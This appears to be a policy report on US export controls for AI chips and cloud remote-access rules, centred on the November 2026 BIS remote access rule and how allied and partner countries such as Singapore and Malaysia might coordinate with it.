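# Coordinating AI chip export controls and cloud access rules among allied countries

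## Background: AI chips, rented computing and export law

Export controls on AI chips are laws that require a company to get government permission, usually a licence, before it sends the most powerful computing chips to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Cloud access rules limit who may use such chips over a network while the chips stay where they are. The United States has controlled the shipment of AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it adopted its first export rule aimed directly at remote access. It cannot make either kind of rule work alone, because the factories that make the chips and the data centres that house them are in many countries, each with its own laws and commercial interests.

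### AI chips and rented computing

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, with performance above the export control threshold. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model to improve its answers, and running the model applies those numbers to a user's request. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than the main processor of an ordinary computer, and has fast links to other chips so that many can work on one model. The best-known examples, such as the A100 and the H200, come from the American company Nvidia. US regulators rank chips chiefly by total processing performance (TPP), which combines the speed of a chip's operations with their numerical precision.

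A data centre is a building full of servers, with the electricity, cooling and network connections they need. A cloud provider rents out computing in data centres it owns or operates. A customer that wants several thousand AI chips signs a contract lasting hours, months or years, and the provider reserves a group of linked machines and issues login credentials. The customer then uploads its data and program, and the chips run for days or weeks. At the end, the customer downloads the trained model, which is a file, or leaves it in the data centre to serve users from there. The customer can do all this from another continent without any chip crossing a border. The landlord of the building, the owner of the chips, the provider and a reseller who found the customer may be four companies in four countries.

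Chinese companies turned to renting chips soon after the first US controls. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese AI company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The trade has since grown a great deal. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-east Asia, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Its customers include Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

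US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diversion, meaning the movement of controlled chips to an unauthorised place, person or use. Public discussion of the case often conflates diversion with renting out chips. Smuggling a server into China always violated US law, but renting out the same server in Malaysia to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent was, by Garekar's account, legal until the US acted in November 2026.

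### How an export control works

The legal reason for that difference is how export controls work. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter has to work through the steps below. The first four follow an outline that BIS (2020) published for exporters.

1. Listed item. The exporter looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics.
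2. Destination. The exporter compares the item's classification with a chart of countries. The same chip may go freely to one country and need a licence for another.
3. End user. Certain people and companies may not receive US goods at all, or may receive them only under licence, even where the item and the country raise no difficulty.
4. End use. Some uses, such as weapons development, trigger a licence requirement wherever the item is going.
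5. Licence. If any of these steps produces a requirement, the exporter applies to BIS. The agency reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which means that it refuses unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve.

Most trade never reaches the last step, and BIS notes that many items under its jurisdiction need no licence to move between foreign countries.

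BIS regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Its *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export chiefly as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, though giving technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country also qualifies. *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers shipments or transmissions from one foreign country to another. *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

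For AI chips, the second step depends heavily on Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The State Department decides which countries are on it, and BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* copies the result into the EAR. The list has more than 20 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately. Whether a company is covered also depends on its ownership, not just its address. A firm in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing is a covered customer, and so is the parent.

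Suppose that, in early 2026, an American supplier wanted to ship a thousand servers to Malaysia for a Singaporean cloud provider that had no Chinese owner and planned to rent them to a Chinese internet company. The supplier could ship the servers even though they were on the control list, because BIS did not in practice require a licence for exports to Malaysia, the provider was not a restricted end user, and ordinary commercial rental was not a restricted end use.

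Renting out computing capacity on servers already in operation was commonly understood to fall outside the regulations. The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results of a calculation. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has since made assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that the firm considers contestable.

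The remote access rule of November 2026 keeps the old reading but narrows it. It places an end-use control on the chips, so anyone who ships them, or later starts using them to serve covered customers on a large scale, needs a licence.

### Why governments restrict AI computing

BIS sets out the official case for controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the remote access rule. It argues that concentrated computing power lets a rival train models that support military and intelligence work, and it lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. Computing is easier to control than algorithms or data because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, while algorithms and data are easy to copy. But the same chip can serve military and civilian purposes, so regulators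 base controls on the quantity of computing and the nationality of the customer, which are easier to establish than purpose. Morrison Foerster describes the policy as part of a wider contest with China that includes civilian and economic uses of AI. If rented chips can train the same models as purchased ones, the reasoning applies equally to both, and BIS (2026) says the purpose of its new rule is to align remote access with the existing controls on shipment.

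The main doubt about restriction is whether it holds China back for long enough to justify its drawbacks. *Where the Chips Fall*, from CSIS, found that the first US rules did not adequately account for how far a developer could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips. It also found that manufacturers could get round the limit on the speed of links between chips by understating the speed or making it adjustable after sale. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond the level at which the controls were meant to hold the country. The phone showed that the technical limits were not fully effective, though it did not prove that China could produce AI chips in volume. The American industry also worries about its own position. Its trade association, SIA (2024), told BIS that overseas markets account for more than 80%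 of US semiconductor sales and that this income pays for the research that keeps American firms ahead. SIA has an interest in that conclusion, and the figure covers every kind of chip, so it overstates what AI chip controls put at risk. *All In*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, described the October 2023 rules as a bet that partner governments would come round to the American position and that China would not replace US technology so quickly that the delay made little difference.

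### Chronology

- 7 October 2022: BIS released controls that blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, a change that CSIS analysed in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022).
- 17 October 2023: BIS widened those controls and closed loopholes in them with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- 13 January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in the last days of the Biden administration.
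- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, as Morrison Foerster recorded in an update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).
- 15 January 2026: BIS published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved certain chip sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
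- 19 November 2026: The remote access rule took effect, three days after BIS filed it, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

American chip policy has changed so often that a government copying it from early 2025 would have had to rewrite its law three times by the end of 2026. In January 2026 Washington made it easier to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and ten months later it made it harder to rent chips of the same class to China. The two decisions are not quite contradictory, because the January rule capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the conditions in the Federal Register require the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. BIS now reviews both sales and rentals case by case. Still, the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*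 that the H200 policy creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder.

### Who has to coordinate

The United States claims authority over nearly every AI chip in the world. According to BIS, the EAR apply to all US-origin items wherever they are. The foreign direct product rule extends this claim to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, including the chips that Nvidia designs in California and a Taiwanese manufacturer produces.

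American officials need help from local governments to enforce the claim. Without it, they cannot enter a data centre in Johor or read a company register in Singapore that is closed to them. ABC News reported that Commerce Department agents made on-site checks of Megaspeed in June 2025 together with Singapore's law enforcement. But Garekar reported that Singapore's home affairs ministry had complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to assist Singapore's own investigations, despite repeated requests.

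"Allied" is a loose word for the governments involved. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are treaty allies of the United States, and each appears in five of the six favoured country groups in BIS's supplement. Four of the six groups track membership of international export control arrangements. Japan and the Netherlands matter mainly because their companies build the machines that make advanced chips. Washington has offered both countries incentives to align with its controls, including the exemptions described in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Bills in the Senate would force them to match US limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

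Singapore and Malaysia, which are partners with no such treaty, host much of the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent. Singapore appears in one of the six groups and Malaysia in none. The remote access rule treats both as places with a high risk of diversion, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Thailand is included even though it has been a treaty ally of the United States since the 1950s, so being an ally does not exempt a country from this category.

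Partners also have different things to lose. Singapore responded to the rule by saying that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other states' export controls, and that it was exploring "trusted access" for its own firms. Malaysia had announced a few days earlier that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of high-performance chips, according to the South Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). Both governments want to keep an industry that grew partly on Chinese demand, and they need American chips to do so.

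### Three tests of coordination

Rules in several countries can look alike on paper and still fail to fit together. Whether they do fit comes down to three tests.

A Chinese AI developer that can no longer rent computing in its own name should also be unable to rent it through a subsidiary, a reseller or a friendly firm in a third country. A fall in the number of openly Chinese contracts is weak evidence that restricted customers have lost access, because the number would also fall if they had successfully hidden their involvement.

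If a provider in Malaysia turns a customer away and a provider in another partner country signs it a month later, Malaysia has lost the revenue and the customer still has access to chips. Governments that expect this have good reason not to be the first to restrict access.

For compliance to be checkable, someone with legal authority must be able to establish who is using which chips, on whose behalf and in what quantity, from records or inspections that a provider cannot easily falsify. Otherwise, a government has only the providers' word that they have stopped serving restricted customers, and it cannot tell whether its allies are complying.

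## Choosing what to regulate: the chip, the data centre or the rental service

An American supplier ships one of the servers from the earlier example to Malaysia for a Singaporean cloud provider. Eight months later the provider signs a one-year contract to rent it and several hundred others to an internet company in Beijing. A government that wants to regulate this can attach its rule to the chips, the data centre that houses them or the rental contract. Its choice determines who needs permission and when, and what the government can do if it later changes its mind.

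A control on the chips applies at shipment. BIS refuses the export or approves it, perhaps with conditions. If approved, the server goes to Malaysia, where it will work for years. BIS gets another decision only if the server moves to a third country, or if its user or use changes within Malaysia. If BIS regrets its approval in the second year, it can block the provider's next order, but the first server stays in place. Officials have relatively little to monitor, which is an advantage, because few companies make the chips and each large shipment is documented.

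A rule on the rental service applies for as long as the contract runs. Suppose a Beijing company rents a server for a year. It depends every day on the provider's electricity, network and login credentials, so if the regulator orders a stop in month four, the provider can close the account that afternoon. The company loses the remaining eight months but keeps whatever it has already downloaded. However, one server may have hundreds of customers over its life, some for only an hour at a time, and none of these rentals passes through customs.

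A rule on the data centre combines the other two approaches by using the government's authority over the chips to set conditions on whom the data centre may serve. BIS took this route in November 2026, partly because it had told companies for the previous 17 years that the rental itself was outside its regulations.

### Why renting fell outside the export rules

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR covered firms that let customers store data or run programs on remote computers. BIS (2009) answered in January that it did not. A provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer, so it exports nothing. Sending the customer controlled software, or manuals and consulting advice that were not public, would still be an export.

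BIS did not regard the cloud provider as the exporter when a foreign customer took the results of a calculation out of the United States, because the benefit went to the customer. The provider also had no duty under the EAR to ask about a customer's nationality.

The letter's treatment of License Exception APP has aged less well. This exemption let companies export certain computers without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. US law in 2009 therefore already limited remote access, through a condition attached to the hardware. BIS held that this condition still applied when the owner used the computer to provide a service that was not subject to the EAR. But it made an exception for clouds in which a customer might draw on many machines at once and nobody could tell which. That was reasonable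 for the pooled computing of 2008, but it fits a large AI rental badly, because the provider knows which machines it has reserved for the customer.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning from computing capacity to software. It concerned online shops whose customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Foreign government agencies could therefore use certain encryption programs on a US server without the licence that a download might require. BIS acknowledged that such transactions might involve an export of technology. DeButts (2014) counted this as the third opinion in a series and thought it completed the guidance on how providers could lawfully serve customers abroad without export authorisation.

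These opinions were letters to individual companies, signed by the director of one BIS division. The 2009 letter warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. BIS could therefore have changed its position without new legislation, but it would have had to explain why its regulations now covered a practice it had twice said they did not cover.

### What the older rules could still reach

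In its 2009 opinion, BIS pointed out that a separate part of the EAR restricts the activities of US persons, including services that involve no controlled item. A US person needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability that the service would do so. But the company seeking the opinion had told BIS that a provider cannot see the application its customer runs, and such a provider will seldom know that the work concerns missiles.

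BIS returned to the subject on 13 May 2025, the day it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, with a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The statement lists activities that might need a licence (BIS, 2025), all of which appear in the Malaysian example. The American supplier might need a licence to ship the server if it knew the provider would use the server to train models for the Beijing company. The provider might need one to start such training on a server it already had, because the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in end use. An American engineer on the provider's staff might need one to support the work. CM Trade Law notes that the shipment scenario also covers non-US exporters.

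The licence requirement in the statement depended on knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it was not a general ban on training models for Chinese companies. It did not cover a provider that trained a shopping assistant for the Beijing company, or one that only ran a finished model, since the statement dealt only with training. BIS also warned that, even without a violation, it could put a foreign company on the Entity List (parties that need a licence to receive US goods) for training models that could support such uses on behalf of companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

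Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that such guidance is not regulation but raises what BIS expects companies to know and check. BIS also told exporters that they may not "self-blind", or avoid learning facts to escape a licence requirement. The statement probably made lawyers more cautious, but it can have done little to stop ordinary commercial rentals, which were lawful unless someone could show knowledge of a military purpose.

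The 2009 and 2025 positions can be reconciled because they concern different transactions. In 2009, BIS said that supplying the service to a customer is not an export. In 2025, it was concerned with the supply of the server to the provider and how the provider then used it. On this reasoning, BIS could penalise the shipment or the change of use, but not the rental itself.

### Three designs

The remote access rule of November 2026 turns that reasoning into a general end-use condition on chips and drops the need to prove a military purpose. It still depends on what the party shipping the chips knows about their use. If a data centre takes on covered customers only later, BIS puts the duty on its owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster explains that the duty applies even to a holder who had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign-made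 goods with a small share of American content does not apply, so the rule still covers chips built into a server assembled in Malaysia.

The condition works abroad wherever the EAR apply to the chips. However, BIS describes it as a control on foreign data centres, so it does not seem to cover a server that has never left Virginia. The Beijing company could then face fewer legal obstacles renting in Virginia than in Malaysia, although the limits on US persons would still apply to its American provider.

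BIS can also write such conditions into a single licence, as it did with the screening duty for Chinese chip buyers in the Federal Register (2026).

A direct control on the rental service would require permission for remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill by the New York Republican Michael Lawler, aims to do this (Congressional Record, 2026). It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to add "remote access" alongside export, reexport and in-country transfer. The bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition would therefore cover servers in Virginia as well as in Malaysia. Several clauses apply to both the person who uses the item and the person who provides the access.

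The bill covers access that a provider gives purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, whereas the November rule requires knowledge. A careless provider could therefore be liable under the bill without having known who its customer was, although the bill does not change the standard for criminal guilt.

Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) summarised the measure as a prohibition on remote access by foreign entities without a licence. That is its eventual effect, but the definition applies only where the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie read this condition to mean that the law might not affect all hosted software and rented infrastructure. Members of the House described the scope differently. Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told colleagues that the definition covered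 persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The printed text names no countries and covers any foreign person, so the Commerce Department would have to narrow the scope.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. An earlier version had also passed the House. The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*). In mid-November ABC News still described the bill only as having passed the House, while senators considered other chip bills. It might have been added to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-focused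 export control measures to the defence bill, but the bills tagged in that report are the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, not the Remote Access Security Act. If the Remote Access Security Act does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The bill is still useful even though BIS has acted. Gabe Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who managed the debate for his party, said that current law does not explicitly cover remote access. The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips, but a company could challenge it by arguing that a server that has not moved has not been transferred. Express authority from Congress would weaken that argument and let BIS deal with data centres inside the United States.

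The remaining design puts duties on providers alone. The Commerce Department proposed such a scheme in 2024, under which American cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report some AI training. In its comments, CTA (2024), the trade association of the American consumer technology industry, traced the proposal to two executive orders, one on malicious cyber activity and one on AI. It objected that a single regime for such different problems was overbroad and would defeat the government's own aims. CTA represents an industry that would bear the cost, but regulators do face a choice, because checks meant to catch hackers have to cover very small accounts, which checks meant to catch large training runs can ignore.

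| | End-use condition on chips | Direct control on remote access | Duties on providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US example | Remote access rule, in force | Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House only | Commerce Department proposal of 2024 |
| Legal hook | Authority over the chips | A statute that treats access like an export | Authority over the company |
| Person liable | Exporter or transferor; later, the data centre's owner or operator | Customer, provider or both, depending on the regulations | Provider |
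| Territorial reach | Foreign data centres with chips under the EAR | Data centres anywhere with items under US jurisdiction | Providers that the state can regulate, whatever chips they use |
| After installation | New licence duty if the use changes | Duty applies to the access, whatever the age of the server | Duties last as long as the customer relationship |
| Withdrawing permission | BIS ends the licence and can block future chips; the server stays | Government ends the permission and the provider closes the account | Provider closes the account, on its own finding or on an order |

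For a group of governments, the most important difference is territorial reach. The United States can put an end-use condition on a server in Malaysia because it claims authority over the chips inside. Malaysia has no comparable claim over an Nvidia server in Brazil, but it can regulate any provider operating in its territory, including one that uses non-American chips. Partner governments are therefore more likely to match the American rule with provider duties, or with a control on services supplied from their territory, than to copy it. The two kinds of law can work together if they define the restricted customer in the same way. Otherwise, the Singaporean provider could serve a customer legally under Malaysian law and still violate the EAR.

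### Hard cases at the boundary

The simplest product a provider sells is a bare server, a whole machine on which the customer installs its own software and may encrypt everything. Guidance that depends on knowing what the customer is training, like that of May 2025, is weakest here. The November rule works better because it is based on the volume of computing, which the provider can find in its own contracts. However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts a user sees. To use the exemption, a provider still needs to know what is running on machines it cannot see into.

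Which control applies can also depend on who owns the servers. If the Beijing company bought the servers itself and rented only floor space and electricity, the supplier would be shipping chips to a covered customer, so the ordinary chip control would apply.

On a managed training platform, the provider's software divides the job among the chips and restarts it after faults, and the provider's engineers may help when a run goes wrong. This makes the service more likely to count as an export under the old opinions, since BIS said in 2009 that non-public technical assistance to a user is technology under the EAR. It also increases the legal risk for American staff, because the activities in the May 2025 statement included support for a training run. The result is rather perverse, because the legal risk is greatest for the provider that sees the most of its customer's work and least for one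 that rents out a bare machine and asks no questions. A ban on self-blinding helps only if investigators can prove that the provider chose not to look. Limits on the volume of computing avoid this problem because they apply equally to managed platforms and bare machines.

A third product is access to a finished model through an interface. The Beijing company sends questions to a model that an American firm has trained and receives answers. It never controls the chips or receives the model. Under the 2014 opinion, this resembles the cloud storefront, where the customer submits data and gets processed data back. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes BIS's long-standing view that hosting software for foreign users is not an export so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

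Through the remote access rule, BIS wants to prevent advanced models from being run, as well as trained, for restricted companies. A company that rents chips to run its own model clearly receives computing power. It is less clear whether a company that pays a model's operator for each answer does, though both use the same chips. The rule's opening summary refers to supplying "compute" and does not mention model interfaces. Under the Remote Access Security Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide, since a query over the internet could count as network access to an item if the Secretary found a serious risk. Allied governments would do well to state explicitly whether their rules cover model interfaces. An interface gives the customer much less than a cluster of chips does, because the customer cannot use it to train a new model from scratch and the operator can limit or record every request.

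Chip rules and rental rules used to differ most in how they treated the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since 17 November 2023 a supplier has needed a licence to send AI chips to such a subsidiary, wherever it is. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the EAR, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. So in the summer of 2026 the subsidiary could not buy a server without a licence, but it could rent an identical one from a local company. The November rule applies the same headquarters test to large rentals.

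The May guidance also shows how hard it is to control chips after they have shipped. BIS told genuine data centre operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice. Making them switch the chips off would have punished operators who may have misread a confusing rule, and American officials could not have collected the servers.

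### Is renting safer than selling?

Renting out chips may be less dangerous than selling them, so there is a reasonable case for treating rental more leniently. If the Beijing company buys a thousand servers and installs them in Shenzhen, it can lend them to a military laboratory and American officials will probably never find out. The servers will also keep working if relations between China and the United States collapse. If the company rents them in Malaysia, the provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can cut the customer off within minutes. American and Malaysian authorities can also question or punish the provider.

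Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, gave the opposing view in the House debate, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". He has a sound point, because renters can keep the models they train. If the Beijing company trains a model for three months and downloads it, closing its account in month four does not recover the model. The November rule also removed the control entry that the AI Diffusion Rule had added for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company can use the downloaded model just as it could if it had trained it on its own chips.

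How much revocation achieves therefore depends on what the customer uses the chips for. Baumgartner warned the House about uses such as surveillance through location tracking or biometric identification, and training models for automated cyber attacks. Closing the account stops a surveillance system that analyses new images every day on rented chips, at least until its operator finds other chips, but a model that has already been trained remains after the account is closed.

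The provider sees the account, the payments and the amount of computing, but it may not see the program, as the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said. The name on the account may also belong to a front company. A government learns what the provider sees only if the law requires the provider to keep records and hand them over, because a provider with unused capacity has little reason to volunteer them.

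Which side has the stronger argument depends on what the customer would do if it could not rent. If it would otherwise have no comparable chips, renting adds to its capability, and the mere possibility of monitoring offers little reassurance. If it would otherwise buy or smuggle them, renting is safer, provided that someone monitors the use and is willing to cut it off. Case-by-case review does not guarantee that BIS will favour the safer arrangement. BIS could license H200 chips for a company in China and refuse the same company a rental in Malaysia, where American agents have at least some chance of visiting the data centre.

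## Applying the US remote access rule of November 2026

The Singaporean provider in Malaysia has to work out whether it needs a licence to serve the Beijing internet company, and its American supplier has to work out whether it needs one for the next shipment of servers. The answer depends on the type of chip, where the customer is headquartered, the volume of computing, what the supplier or provider knows, and what the customer runs. A separate licence requirement applies to shipments to Malaysia, whoever the customers are.

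The rule uses "SI" where older documents use "AI". Following an executive order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so its term "advanced SI semiconductors" means AI chips.

### Which chips and which customers

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers the chips in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List and the computers in entry 4A090. It also covers related products listed elsewhere because they use encryption, and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so the control can also apply to foreign-made chips.

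The *de minimis* exclusion, which usually exempts foreign-made goods with little American content, is not available here. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision and says it applies when there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain. On that wording, a Malaysian company that builds American chips into its own servers might lose the exclusion because another company in the chain knew of a prohibited use.

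BIS applies the control to computing that a data centre supplies directly or indirectly "to or for" a covered customer. "Indirectly" covers computing that reaches the Beijing company through a reseller. "For" seems to cover computing supplied to a Singaporean software firm that trains a model on the Beijing company's behalf.

BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, which goes further than the headquarters test. A Singaporean start-up does not become a covered customer just because an investor in Shanghai holds 30% of it. But the supplier has to identify the investor and then ask whether the start-up is really run from Singapore.

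The new control concerns data centres that have customers from arms-embargoed countries but are located elsewhere. Some early press coverage got the location wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described new restrictions on data centres in the embargoed countries themselves, but suppliers already needed a licence to send AI chips to China.

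### Counting to 12 million

The rule requires a licence only for a "significant" volume of computing, which means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. One server usually holds eight chips, so a contract for several hundred servers is well over the limit.

The count covers a single data centre or several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the provider splits the Beijing contract between Johor and a linked site in Indonesia, it has to add the two parts together. Sites that only share an owner seem to count separately.

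Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count the sites' computing power together, and to consider separating the computing for covered customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but an operator could also use it to stay under the limit deliberately. For example, it could give the Beijing company 11 million TPP at each of two unconnected sites. The company could not easily train one model across both sites, but it could run a finished model on the two almost as well as on a single large site.

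It is unclear whether the 12 million applies to each customer or to all covered customers together. BIS's description of the new § 744.24(a)(1) refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed place, and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* also uses the singular. But BIS uses the plural "companies" in its summary of the rule and its passage on later changes of use, as does Morrison Foerster. The word "aggregate" is also ambiguous because it could mean adding up chips or adding up customers.

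Whether the limit applies to each customer or to their combined total makes a large difference in practice. Suppose the provider rents 5 million TPP to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. If the limit applies per customer, the provider needs no licence and could fill the whole data centre with Chinese customers of that size. If it applies to the total of 15 million, the third customer puts the provider over the limit and it needs a licence.

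A limit per customer fits BIS's stated aim of hindering the training of advanced models, because three unrelated companies do not train one model together. A limit on the total across all covered customers would be harder to evade, because a customer could not get around it by renting through several front companies. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate covered customers from everyone else makes most sense if all covered customers count towards one total. The firm names the threshold and how to count towards it as key issues for industry to raise with BIS. Until BIS answers, a cautious provider will count all its covered customers together.

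### What the supplier knows, and when

The exporter needs a licence if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to serve covered customers above the limit. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. Suppose the American supplier ships in March to a provider that has no Chinese customers and gives no sign of wanting any. The supplier needs no licence under this control, and it does not become liable for the March shipment if the provider signs the Beijing company in November. But it has to take the Beijing contract into account before it ships anything more.

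From November, the data centre's operator is responsible for getting a licence when its use of the chips changes. If the operator moves from a permitted use to serving covered customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. The same duty applies to a company that bought the data centre from a bankrupt owner. An existing customer's growth can also trigger it. If a customer renting 10 million TPP later adds another 3 million, the provider goes over the limit even though it has no new customers and no chips have moved.

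BIS assigns the duty to the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". This is clear enough when one company fills every role, but the chip owner, the landlord and the provider are often separate companies, and each could assume that another will apply for the licence. They will probably need a contract clause that forbids the provider from serving covered customers above the limit unless someone has obtained a licence.

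### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. BIS says that their functions do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption might cover some parts of a company's business but not others. Alibaba, for example, runs online shops, rents out computing and develops the Qwen family of AI models. A data centre in Malaysia could supply any amount of computing for the program that suggests products to Alibaba's shoppers, but it would need a licence to supply the same amount for training Qwen. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported that Alibaba warned on 19 November that the new rules could affect some of its plans for data centres around the world, and said it was still assessing the consequences. The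 warning is plausible. American suppliers already needed a licence to send AI chips to Alibaba's foreign subsidiaries, so renting from local companies was the obvious way for it to use more of those chips abroad.

The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, and a customer can use the same chips to rank videos one week and train a language model the next. That change of use would need a licence, but nothing visible happens when the customer makes it. BIS's summary also does not explain how to count mixed use. If a customer uses 20 million TPP for recommendations and 5 million for a chatbot, the relevant figure could be 25 million or 5 million. The lower figure fits the exemption's purpose better, but a provider that relies on it should be able to show which machines did which work.

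### The licence and the 90-day deadline

BIS reviews applications case by case and has not committed to approving or refusing them. An application to serve a large training project will be hard to get approved, because BIS wants to weaken covered companies' ability to train advanced models. BIS could also attach conditions to an approval. For example, it could require a data centre in Malaysia to meet the same screening duty that the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register already places on Chinese chip buyers, and add limits on volume or use.

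Data centres that were already serving covered customers above the limit before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS uses the word "obtain", so applying by that date would not be enough. Whether a provider meets the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications.

A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS does not describe the continued service as a violation at this point, which is consistent with its old position that renting out computing is not an export. The threat is serious for a provider that intends to buy new chips every year, but weaker for one with a full data centre and no plans to expand, at least until its machines need replacing.

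These 90 days are for existing services, although Johnson reported them as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to get licences. Shipments get separate, shorter relief, which Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying goods that were already on their way.

### Deployments from before the rule

In the rule, BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "a series of significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments in which companies from D:5 countries or Macau had remote access. A provider that served a Chinese company in 2024 needs to know whether it only has to comply from now on or could also face penalties for that service.

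In its explanation, BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, under which a supplier already needs a licence to ship AI chips "for" companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. That wording might support a case over past shipments, depending on how broadly "for" is read. A narrow reading covers only chips that the Beijing company or its subsidiary receives. On a broader reading, a supplier that sent servers to Malaysia so that a local provider could serve the Beijing company was also shipping them "for" that company, and needed a licence even before the new control.

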